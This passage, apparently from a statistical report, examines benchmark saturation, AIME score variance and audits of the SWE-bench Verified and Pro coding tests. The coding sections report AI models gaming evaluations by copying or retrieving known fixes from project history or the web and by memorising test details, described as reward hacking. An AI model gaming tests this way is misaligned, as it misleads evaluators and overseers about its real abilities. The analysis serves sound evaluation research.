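| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.0001 | 8.7 |

A high index therefore doesn't mean that an ordinary test would find no difference. LiveCodeBench counts as highly saturated, but its first and fifth models are 2.9 standard errors apart. Akhtar and colleagues treat models as statistically similar when their gap is less than 1.96 of the index's standard errors. By that rule, even the 11.4-point gap on Humanity's Last Exam counts as similar, because it is only 1.2 of those standard errors.

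The ordinary calculation also needs an adjustment because the first and fifth of five models are the two extremes. Even if five models were equally good and their errors independent, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would exceed 1.96 standard errors about 29% of the time. A threshold of about 2.7 standard errors corrects for this. The gaps on LiveCodeBench, TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam all exceed it, and the gap in the example with 95% and 92% is almost exactly equal to it. A paired comparison would usually make the gaps clearer.

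Restoring the full $n$ would not be enough to fix the index, because its categories also don't match the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. A gap of that size gives an index of 0.02, which counts as "low" saturation, and a benchmark reaches "high" only when the gap is below 0.6 standard errors. This strict cut-off makes "high" harder to reach, while the square root makes it easier, and the two effects cancel out at about 116 items. On longer tests, "high" can apply to models that an ordinary unpaired test would separate, with gaps of up to 3.4 standard errors on 1,000 items and 6.0 on 10,000.

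Using the full $n$ with the same categories would wrongly label MATH-500 as having low saturation. Its first and fifth models score 99.2% and 98.2%, a difference of five items. If each score comes from a single run, that lead cannot be significant under the six-item rule, whatever the pattern of right and wrong answers.

Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root of $n$ because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full $n$ the largest would have had tiny standard errors and very low indices. But larger tests are meant to reduce the standard error. A better defence is that leaderboard scores contain noise that more items do not remove, such as differences in prompts and scoring, and that items from a common source carry less information than the same number of independent items. Some discount may therefore be reasonable, but the study does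 not show that it should be as steep as a square root.

When they tested the full $n$ instead of the square root, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category. The order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated was much more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would be an identical order). The index is therefore useful for comparing how tightly scores are bunched on different benchmarks, but the headline count of 29 depends heavily on the square root and the cut-offs.

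### Age, test size and private test sets

In a joint analysis of all the recorded properties, age and test size had the most consistent links with the index. The link with test size comes partly from the index's formula, which includes the number of items. With top scores of 95% and 92%, going from 1,000 to 100,000 items lowers the index from 0.79 to about 0.10 without any change in the models. The link still reflects a real benefit of larger tests, which can separate models with closer scores.

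The evidence that age affects saturation is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, and age stood out only in the joint analysis. The study also compared different benchmarks at one point in time instead of following each one as it aged. Most had to be in regular use to be included, so the sample may miss old benchmarks that developers abandoned because they were saturated. That would make the effect of age look smaller than it is.

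Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they reject the idea that private test sets delay it. Akhtar and Reuel go further in their slides, which list the idea as a myth. But only four of the benchmarks were private, and 56 were public. Even if all 29 saturated benchmarks had been public, the best possible result for private tests, an exact test would have given a p-value of 0.11. With only four private benchmarks, this comparison could not have shown a significant benefit, so the lack of one is weak evidence that private test sets don't help. Private test sets are also meant to stop models from memorising the answers, and a test can do that well and still saturate.

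The same caution applies to the other comparisons. Saturation did not differ meaningfully between 28 benchmarks with fixed answer choices and 31 with open-ended answers, but comparing groups this small can reliably detect only differences of about 36 percentage points or more in the share of saturated benchmarks. English-only benchmarks were saturated more often than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average, which Akhtar and colleagues consider the likelier explanation. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. This is more encouraging for anyone designing a new test, though the groups were again small.

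### When saturation means mastery

Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation can be a good sign. If a test is valid and covers a well-defined skill, top models may all score near the ceiling because they have mastered it. Saturation is a problem when the models still differ in ways that matter but the test is too small, easy or narrow to show it. Faulty marking can also create a false ceiling, as audits of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified have found.

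The top score helps to tell these cases apart. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the saturation index to benchmarks grouped by type of task. The saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores, as mastery would produce. Most writing benchmarks and two sets of questions with more ambiguous answers, Natural Questions and QuAC, were also saturated, but their top scores were well below the maximum. Majumdar argues that some tasks have a limit below 100% because the prompt doesn't determine what a good answer is, and no model can supply the missing information. The results fit this explanation, but inconsistent marking or a weakness that current models share would produce the same pattern.

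A near-perfect score may not show mastery either. Schmon argues in *Measuring the Ruler* that a benchmark has to be validated for each kind of system, because the same score can support different conclusions about systems with different training histories. For example, two models might both score 99% on a set of school mathematics problems, even though one was trained extensively on near-copies of the problems and the other on none. On this view, saturation is a reason to check whether the test still measures the skill in current models.

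Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* that developers often respond to saturation by replacing the benchmark with a harder one. That makes sense for ranking the best models, but a saturated test can still show that a model has become worse. If a developer's current model scores 99% on MATH-500 and its successor scores 95%, the successor gets 20 fewer items right, which is a statistically significant drop regardless of how the two models' errors overlap.

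## Competition mathematics: rankings from 30 questions

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is much harder and much shorter than MATH-500. The Mathematical Association of America sets it for school students who did well in an earlier contest. Each paper has 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a computer can mark the paper. The median student gets four to six right. The association sets two versions each year, and together their 30 questions became a standard test of *reasoning models*, language models that work through a problem at length before they answer.

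Each question is worth 3.3 points, so under the six-item rule, no lead below 20 points can be significant on a single run. Averaging several runs makes smaller leads detectable, but developers average different numbers of runs. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 21 open models and found published AIME scores based on anywhere from one run to 64.

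### One model, many scores

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine small open models, with about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, 20 times each on the 2024 AIME questions. Between runs, they changed only the random seed, which determines a model's random word choices. Scores on the AIME and a similar 40-question contest varied by 5 to 15 points.

The paper calls these figures standard deviations, but the upper end of the range is too large to be one. If a model's answers to 30 questions are independent, the standard deviation of its score is at most 9.1 points, and it reaches that maximum only when the model has an even chance of answering each question correctly. In the paper's later ten-run tests of 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models, the standard deviation was between 3 and 8 points.

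*Evaluation is All You Need* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists individual runs of one of the nine models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. It correctly answered six of the 30 questions from 2024 (20%) in one run and 13 (43%) in another. The standard deviation across runs was about 6 points. Averages of 64 runs varied far less. When the researchers repeated all 64, this model's average stayed at 31.2%, and the averages of three larger models changed by at most 1.4 points.

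Bigger models' scores also vary between runs. For the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft team ran several models 50 times each on the 2025 questions. Scores ranged from 30% to 70% for a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, and from 70% to 100% for OpenAI's o3-mini. The DeepSeek model's standard deviation was only 5.8 points, so these ranges seem to come from smoothed curves, which stretch the extremes. Even so, Abdin and colleagues warn that two averages of five runs can differ by 5 to 10 points.

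Scores also depend on the test conditions. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, moved scores by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, a setting that excludes unlikely words, moved them by up to 8. Running the same model on five different computer clusters also changed its score by up to 8 points, though part of that may be chance, since ten-run averages of such a model on five identical clusters would typically differ by four or five points from highest to lowest. Zhu and colleagues found differences of up to 3.9 points between versions of the test that present the diagrams differently. More runs cannot remove the effect of different conditions, so a fair comparison has to test both models in the same way.

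### Re-testing published gains

In early 2025, many researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and reported higher scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested nine of these models under the same conditions, with ten runs each. Each score below is the average across runs, plus or minus the standard deviation of a single run. The last two columns show each model's lead over the baseline divided by the standard error of that lead, calculated from the variation between runs.

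| Model | 2024 questions | 2025 questions | 2024 lead, in standard errors | 2025 lead, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (baseline) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | – | – |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
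| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 3.2 | 3.7 |

For DeepScaleR on the 2024 questions, the standard error of the lead is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4.8^2 + 6.6^2}{10}} \approx 2.6 \text{ points}$$

and the lead is 8.3 points. With ten runs per model, a single comparison is significant at about 2.1 standard errors. But nine models each had a chance to beat the baseline by luck, and a threshold of about 3.15 allows for that. FastCuRL and DeepScaleR pass it on the 2024 questions, and only DeepScaleR passes it on the 2025 questions. This agrees with the paper's own verdict that DeepScaleR alone brought robust gains.

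Open-RS is the clearest case of a reported gain that the re-test did not reproduce. Its developers reported improvements of 10 to 15 points on the AIME and two other tests. In the re-test, its three versions scored 0.2, 2.6 and 1.0 points above the baseline on the 2024 AIME questions, all within run-to-run variation.

One of the paper's charts makes the case against these methods look stronger than it is, because it shows their improvements falling inside the spread of the baseline's individual runs. An average of ten runs is about three times as precise as a single run, so an improvement can fall inside that spread and still be too large for run-to-run variation to explain.

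Other gains were large and appeared on both years' questions. Supervised fine-tuning, which here meant training on worked solutions from a stronger model, did especially well. OpenThinker, which started from a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model, raised its score from 12.3% to 30.5% on the 2024 questions and from 7.3% to 26.0% on the 2025 ones. Reinforcement learning also worked for Open Reasoner Zero, which rose from 3.3% to 19.7% and from zero to 15.7% on the 2024 and 2025 questions, respectively.

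### Question sampling and answer sampling

The plus-or-minus figures in the table describe how much a model's score changes when it answers the same 30 questions again, not how much it would change on 30 new ones. A model that always solves the same nine questions and fails the other 21 scores 30% on every run, so its run-to-run variation is zero, but it could easily solve seven or twelve questions in a new set of 30.

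The law of total variance separates the two sources of error. Let $p$ be the model's chance of solving a given question, which differs from question to question. If the model answers each of $n$ questions $k$ times, the square of its score's standard error is

$$\underbrace{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{n}}_{\text{which questions were asked}} + \underbrace{\frac{\operatorname{E}[p(1-p)]}{nk}}_{\text{how the model happened to answer}}$$

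where Var is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) across the population of questions and E is the average. The number of runs, $k$, appears only in the second term. With one run, the two terms add up to the usual formula for the standard error, squared.

For the baseline, which scored 28.7% on 30 questions, the usual formula gives a standard error of 8.3 points, or a variance of 68. Run-to-run variation accounts for 23 of that (4.8²). The remaining 45 comes from the choice of questions, which corresponds to a standard error of 6.7 points.

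| Runs per question | Error from answers | Error from questions | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| 64 | 0.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Using 64 runs instead of one removes almost all the error caused by answers varying between runs, but it lowers the total error by only about a fifth. Reducing the remaining error requires more questions.

When two models answer the same questions, the lead depends less on which questions were chosen than a single score does, but one model's advantage still varies between questions. If that advantage has a standard deviation of 20 points, a lead measured on 30 questions has a standard error of at least $20/\sqrt{30}$, or 3.7 points, however many runs the evaluators do. Adding this to the run-to-run error would reduce DeepScaleR's 2024 lead from 3.2 standard errors to 1.9. The true figure depends on question-level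 results. DeepScaleR's nearly identical lead on the 2025 questions is therefore better evidence than a hundred more runs on the 2024 questions would have been.

### The fall from 2024 to 2025

Every model in the re-test table scored lower on the 2025 questions. The baseline lost 6.4 points, DeepScaleR 6.7 and II-Thought 8.0. A harder exam can lower every score without changing the leads, as happened with the new ImageNet images, so changes in the leads are more informative than the drops in score.

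Error bars based on run-to-run variation can be misleading. LIMR, which is Qwen2.5-Math-7B with added reinforcement learning, scored 30.7% on the 2024 questions, while the original model scored 20.7%. By run-to-run variation, that lead is more than six standard errors. On the 2025 questions, LIMR scored lower than the original model, 7.8% to 8.7%.

Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute such reversals to overfitting, which is plausible. Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) point out in *MathArena* that the 2024 questions are widely available online, which makes it hard to tell reasoning from memory. Developers may also have kept whichever version of a model did best on those questions. But two sets of 30 questions are weak evidence for overfitting. If LIMR's advantage also varied by 20 points from question to question, the change in its lead would be about 1.9 standard errors, which chance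 could nearly explain. Both models also solved fewer than three of the 2025 questions on average, so that test could show little difference between them. On MATH-500, LIMR kept a lead of 12 points.

AIME exams also vary widely in difficulty for models. Abdin and colleagues tested models on the exams from 1983 to 2025 and found that most did substantially worse on 1994 and 2025 than on other years. The 1994 questions had been public for three decades, so a low score on one year's exam does not by itself show that models had memorised the others.

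### Reasoning training in other models

The re-test covered small open models from early 2025. Its most negative result applies only to extra reinforcement learning for a model that had already been trained to reason. DeepSeek made this baseline model by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the output of its much larger R1 model. Without that training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 11.3% on the 2024 questions in the same re-test, 17 points less than the baseline.

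Abdin and colleagues report a case in which reinforcement learning clearly helped a larger model that had already been trained to reason. Phi-4-reasoning has 14 billion parameters and scored 63.1% on the 2025 AIME, averaged over 50 runs. After a short phase of reinforcement learning on about 6,000 mathematics problems, it scored 78.0%. The gain of 14.9 points has a standard error of 1.1 points from run-to-run variation, so that variation cannot explain it. The team had chosen which version to keep by its score on the 2024 questions, which slightly inflates the 2024 result, but the 2025 questions appeared after the team had finalised the training data. The model also gained 5.3 points on Omni-MATH, which has more than 4,000 problems, so a lucky set of questions is unlikely to explain the improvement either.

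### Scoring repeated runs

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests as short as the AIME. Zhu and colleagues instead calculate the number from the precision required. If $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\varepsilon$ the acceptable error, the number of runs must be at least

$$\left(\frac{1.645 \times s}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

for 90% confidence. To measure DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B's average on the 2024 questions to within one point, they estimate that evaluators need 93 runs. For GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 science questions, the same model needs only 26.

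Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose a Bayesian score that includes a measure of uncertainty. Starting from a flat prior, the method estimates a model's chance of answering each question correctly as $(s+1)/(N+2)$, where $s$ is the number of correct answers in $N$ attempts. The model's score is the average of these estimates over all questions. This orders models the same way as plain averages, but neighbouring models share a rank unless the gap between their scores is large enough, relative to its uncertainty, to give 95% confidence in their order. With 80 runs on the 2025 AIME, 20 models fell into 11 ranks.

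Shared ranks help prevent readers from making too much of small leads. Scores near the ceiling still need careful interpretation, because the estimate pulls every score towards 50%. A model that answers all 30 questions correctly in all eight runs would score only 90%.

The method also measures performance only on the questions in the test. Hariri and colleagues simulated two models with true scores of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions. After 80 runs, the better model ranked higher 84% of the time. Reaching 95% confidence took about 199 runs, or nearly 6,000 answers from each model, and a new exam could still reverse the order.

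### AIME scores and their replacements in 2026

The strongest models now score close to 100% on the AIME. Vals AI's *AIME* page (2026) combines the 2024 and 2025 questions and runs each model eight times, for 480 answers. In April 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranked first with 98.13%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT 5.2 and Meta's Muse Spark, both with 96.88%. The lead is six answers, 471 against 465. A single question could account for the gap between Gemini and GPT 5.2, if Gemini solved it on all eight attempts and GPT 5.2 on only two. Vals AI has retired the test as saturated.

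At this level, many of the remaining errors come from inconsistency. The research group Epoch AI looked at four of the hardest AIME problems. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 69% on them, but it solved each one at least once in four attempts.

The AIME is still useful for small models, which have more room to improve. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested training methods on models of up to 8 billion parameters. It used 120 questions from three years of the AIME and another contest, with eight answers to each. If a model's runs vary as much as the DeepSeek baseline's, a change in its score has a run-to-run standard error of about 1.2 points. That is precise enough to establish the 17-point loss found for one training set-up, but not a one-point change.

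For the strongest models, developers have moved to harder tests. Several, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, have used results or problem sets from MathArena, a platform that ETH Zurich and the institute INSAIT maintain. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the platform, gives these top scores as of May 2026:

| Test | Items | One item, in points | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA Mathematical Olympiad 2026 (written proofs) | 6 | 16.7 | 98% |
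| Apex (very hard contest problems) | 12 | 8.3 | 80% |
| ArXivLean (computer-checked proofs of research results) | 41 | 2.4 | 17% |
| Apex Shortlist (hard contest problems) | 48 | 2.1 | 94% |
| BrokenArXiv (refusing to "prove" false statements) | 87 | 1.1 | 72% |
| ArXivMath (research questions with a definite answer) | 103 | 1.0 | 74% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the top score on all six. Its 34-point lead on BrokenArXiv is nearly five standard errors, even without pairing. Its 7-point lead over GPT-5.4 on ArXivMath is only about one standard error, so settling that comparison would require question-level results. *Beyond Benchmarks* cautions that proof contests are too small to compare models reliably and are suitable only for tracking overall progress.

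Developers also report results from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which has six problems worth seven points each. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a model from the Chinese company RedNote achieved the first perfect score by an AI in July 2026. The best AI systems of the previous year, from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had scored 35 out of 42. The seven-point difference equals one problem, and the scores come from different exams.

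The second batch of First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics, has ten questions. The best model answered six or seven correctly, according to *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). In a single run, a model with seven right answers could show a statistically significant lead only over a rival with at most one.

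## Coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and broken tasks near the ceiling

Unlike an AIME question, a software bug usually has many correct solutions, and automatic marking sometimes rejects one of them. If this happens on enough tasks, the highest achievable score falls below 100%, and the best models can be close to it even when their scores seem to leave plenty of room for improvement.

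### How hidden tests grade a code change

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, a user had reported a problem, and a programmer had fixed it and added tests, short programs that check how the code behaves. The model receives the user's report and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code to solve the problem.

Two groups of tests then grade the result. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on the programmer's fix, so they check whether the model solved the problem. Pass-to-pass tests pass on both versions, so they check whether the model broke anything else. The model has no access to the tests and gets credit only if all of them pass.

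The programmer wrote the tests to confirm one particular fix, which makes them unreliable for judging other fixes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives the example of a report that a machine-learning library ignored a setting called `copy`. To pass, a model's fix had to display a warning in the exact words the programmers had chosen in a discussion the model could not see.

OpenAI worked with 93 developers to screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a severe problem. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might fail valid solutions and 38.3% for unclear descriptions. In all, OpenAI discarded 68.3%. It kept as many of the hardest remaining tasks as possible and drew the others at random from the roughly 540 left to reach 500. These 500 tasks make up SWE-bench Verified, so each is worth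 0.2 percentage points.

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% on the original SWE-bench. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

### The February 2026 audit

Over six months, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, or by 30 tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found that 82 of them (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

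In 49 of these tasks the tests were too narrow, meaning they required one specific way of writing the fix. One task is to make a diagram-drawing program read the type labels in Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name is not in the description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In 26 tasks the tests were too wide, meaning they checked for things that were not in the description. For example, one task describes only one of three separate problems that a programmer had fixed in a mathematics library function, but its tests check all three. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

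The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of Verified, more than double the 7.4% of MedQA questions that physicians judged unfit. If no model could pass any of them, the ceiling would be 83.6%, and a model with 80.9% would be only 13 or 14 tasks below it. The engineers looked only at tasks that o3 had trouble with. Some of the other 362 may have tests that are too weak, which an audit of failures wouldn't reveal.

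Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, checked all 500 tasks for overly strict tests. They showed each task's description and tests to two language models from different companies and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Both models answered no for 117 tasks, or 23%. Among tasks classified from earlier evidence, both answered no for 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones, though most of the classified tasks were clear-cut cases.

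Aggarwal and Hu then had a language model loosen the strict tests, and re-marked 2,186 failed solutions from the top 30 leaderboard entries. Of these, 61% now passed. If all the newly passing solutions were correct, each entry would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 of the 30 would change rank. But some were probably wrong, because loosening a sound test also lets more solutions through. When the researchers made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed solutions passed, so the gain of 33 to 60 tasks is an upper limit.

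### What a lead near the ceiling measures

Let $f$ be the share of tasks that are faulty, $s$ the share of sound tasks that a model solves, and $g$ the share of faulty tasks that it passes anyway. Then

$$\text{score} = (1-f)\,s + f\,g$$

If $g$ is zero, the score cannot exceed $1-f$. If $g$ is above zero, one model can lead another solely because it passes more of the faulty tasks. Suppose models A and B solve the same 397 of the other 418 tasks in Verified, and assume that those 418 are all sound. A passes none of the 82 faulty tasks and B passes 16, perhaps because B has memorized the names that the tests require. A then scores 79.4% and B scores 82.6%.

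B passes all 16 of the tasks that only one model passes, so the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of about 0.00003. Chance does not plausibly explain the lead, but B is no better than A at solving the tasks as described. A test with 5,000 tasks and the same share of faulty tasks would show the same 3.2-point lead with a smaller standard error, but the lead would still be wrong as a measure of programming skill.

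Faulty tasks also leave less room to measure a real improvement. If all 82 are impossible, the model that scored 80.9% failed only 13 or 14 solvable tasks. A rival can gain only on those, and the six-item rule still applies.

### Models that had seen the answers

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the six-month improvement in the best score. The tests for one of them require a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. But GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, the web software involved, had added this setting around version 4.1.

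OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks, in conversations of up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did this for one task when given only the task's ID.

These examples are strong evidence that the models' training data included some of the tasks. They don't show how much this raised the scores, because OpenAI published examples without saying how often they occurred. Some of the 31 solutions may not have come from memory, since a model can sometimes guess a name or infer it from the surrounding code. OpenAI still concluded that improvements on Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real-world programming. It stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

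### SWE-bench Pro and the 70% ceiling

SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. People wrote extra requirements for each task to clarify its description. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* also reported an audit of SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, classing 200 (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each suspicious task and classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

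The best model had already scored 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed some of the broken ones. By the formula above, it passed at least 34% of them, even if it solved every sound task. If it solved 90% of the sound tasks, it passed 58% of the broken ones.

Part of the explanation is that "broken" covers faults with opposite effects. Overly strict tests and missing or misleading instructions make correct solutions fail. Low-coverage tests check only part of what the task requires, so incomplete solutions pass. The engineers saw low coverage as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, while the figure from the agents' review was 4.1%, or 30 tasks. Counting those tasks as passable raises the ceiling to about 75% on the engineers' figures and 77% on the agents', both still below 80.3%.

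The remaining passes must come from tasks on which correct solutions often, but not always, fail. On Verified, the 30 best entries passed an average of 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged, compared with 88% of the others. A model may pass a flagged task because it happens to choose the name or wording that the tests expect. It may also remember the original fix or look it up during the evaluation, and a copy of that fix passes even the strictest tests because the programmer wrote them for it.

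Tests that are too weak may distort scores as much as tests that are too strict. SWE-ABS, a study cited by Aggarwal and Hu, found that stronger tests rejected about 20% of the solutions that Verified's tests had accepted from the top 30 entries. That is roughly 75 tasks per entry, more than the 33 to 60 on which overly strict tests may be rejecting correct solutions. Some of the added tests may also be too strict, so it isn't clear whether the published scores are too high or too low overall.

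### Looking up the fix

The US standards agency NIST uses the term *solution contamination* for cases where an agent solves a task using information it would not have in the realistic setting. SWE-bench tasks are vulnerable to this because the fixes are on the public web. Some versions of the test environment also included the project's later history, which contained the fix.

In mid-2026, Cursor, which makes AI coding software, measured how retrieving known fixes affects scores on SWE-bench Pro. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the known fix in 63% of the tasks it solved. When Cursor removed the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

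The score fell by only 14 points, although successes with a retrieved fix made up about 55% of all tasks, so the model could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. A leading model solved 351 tasks by copying the original solution from GitHub, and it still solved 237 of them after the researchers blocked the site.

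Looking up fixes can change how models rank because some do it far more than others. When lookups were restricted, Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0% on SWE-bench Pro, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. On the related SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points before the restrictions and trailed it by 4.5 points afterwards.

Even with the fixes blocked, a coding model's score depends on its *scaffold*, the software that lets it read files and run commands. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, compared models in one simple scaffold. The developers had reported 57.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. In the common scaffold, GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% and Opus 56.7%, so GPT-5.4's 4.3-point lead became a 6.2-point deficit. GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% when the Center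 ran it in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. A buyer who plans to use each model in its developer's software may reasonably prefer to compare them that way, but that comparison measures the model and the software together.

### How far to trust the auditors

OpenAI audits benchmarks on which its own models compete. Evidence that the tests reject correct solutions gives it an excuse for some of its models' failures, and as a leading developer, it influences which benchmark other companies report when it recommends one. Its choice of tasks also affected the result. It audited the SWE-bench Verified tasks that were hard for o3, so it was bound to find mainly tests that reject correct solutions rather than tests that accept wrong ones.

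On the other hand, OpenAI had built Verified and had recommended Pro, so both audits contradicted its own earlier judgements. It also published evidence against its own model, and it needs accurate scores for its safety decisions. Other auditors, with different interests, have found problems on a similar scale:

| Auditor | Test | Tasks affected | Share of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Verified | 82 faulty, among 138 reviewed | 16% |
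| Aggarwal and Hu | Verified | 117 with overly strict tests | 23% |
| OpenAI, July 2026, agents | Pro | 200 broken | 27% |
| OpenAI, July 2026, engineers | Pro | 249 broken | 34% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Pro | 258 with overly strict tests | 35% |
| Dan and colleagues | Pro | 480 repaired or removed | 66% |

Aggarwal and Hu work at Purdue University. They checked their method against OpenAI's earlier screening and used an OpenAI model as a judge, so their results are not fully independent of OpenAI's. Dan and colleagues work at Reflection AI and at Scale AI, which maintains SWE-bench Pro. Their total is high partly because it includes 228 tasks whose only specific repair was to the grading files or to a note about the test environment. In 156 tasks, or 21%, the main fault was that the tests required something the instructions left out or contradicted.

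The startup Datacurve had already criticised SWE-bench Pro in May 2026. According to VentureBeat, it drew 30 tasks at random, ran ten model set-ups three times on each, and had a language model judge the solutions. Pro's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. Datacurve also found that two Claude models had copied the fix from the project history in more than 12% of the attempts it reviewed. It found no such copying by GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

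These figures are less precise than the 900 attempts suggest, because attempts at the same task share its faults. If 9 of 30 randomly chosen tasks were faulty, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark would run from 17% to 48%. Datacurve was also launching a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, so its finding about strict tests is credible mainly because later audits of the full set agree with it.

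### What happened when Scale AI repaired the test

For version 2 of SWE-bench Pro, released in October 2026, Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, which left 642. When they reworded an instruction to correct a confirmed fault, an engineer who had not seen the original fix had to solve the task using only the new text. They also cut off internet access and graded each solution in a fresh copy of the environment.

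The repairs show that faulty tasks had lowered scores. In one task, the tests rejected every solution because they expected an application's name without its ".app" ending, which the instructions did not mention. Once the instructions stated this requirement, all five systems in the comparison solved the task.

After the faults were repaired, the test was nearly saturated. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, failing four, and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1%, failing six. Four failures leave too little room for any model to show a significant improvement over Opus 5 in a single run. Dan and colleagues write that small differences among the strongest systems "are not capability differences", though it is more accurate to say that this test cannot show whether they are.

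Somewhat larger leads can be statistically significant even this close to the ceiling. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.9%, 2.5 points behind Opus 5, and failed 20 tasks to Opus 5's four. Even if the two systems never failed the same task, the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.0015. Each system ran in its developer's own scaffold, so part of the lead may be due to the scaffolds. The models may also have memorised some of the fixes in training, which cutting off internet access does not prevent.

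### Coding tests at the end of 2026

Developers now emphasise newer tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for that model, features Terminal-Bench 4.0, which grades the state in which an agent leaves a computer at the end of a task. Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5.2 in November included two other tests, with these scores as reported by Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*:

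| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% | 42.8% | 41.1% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |

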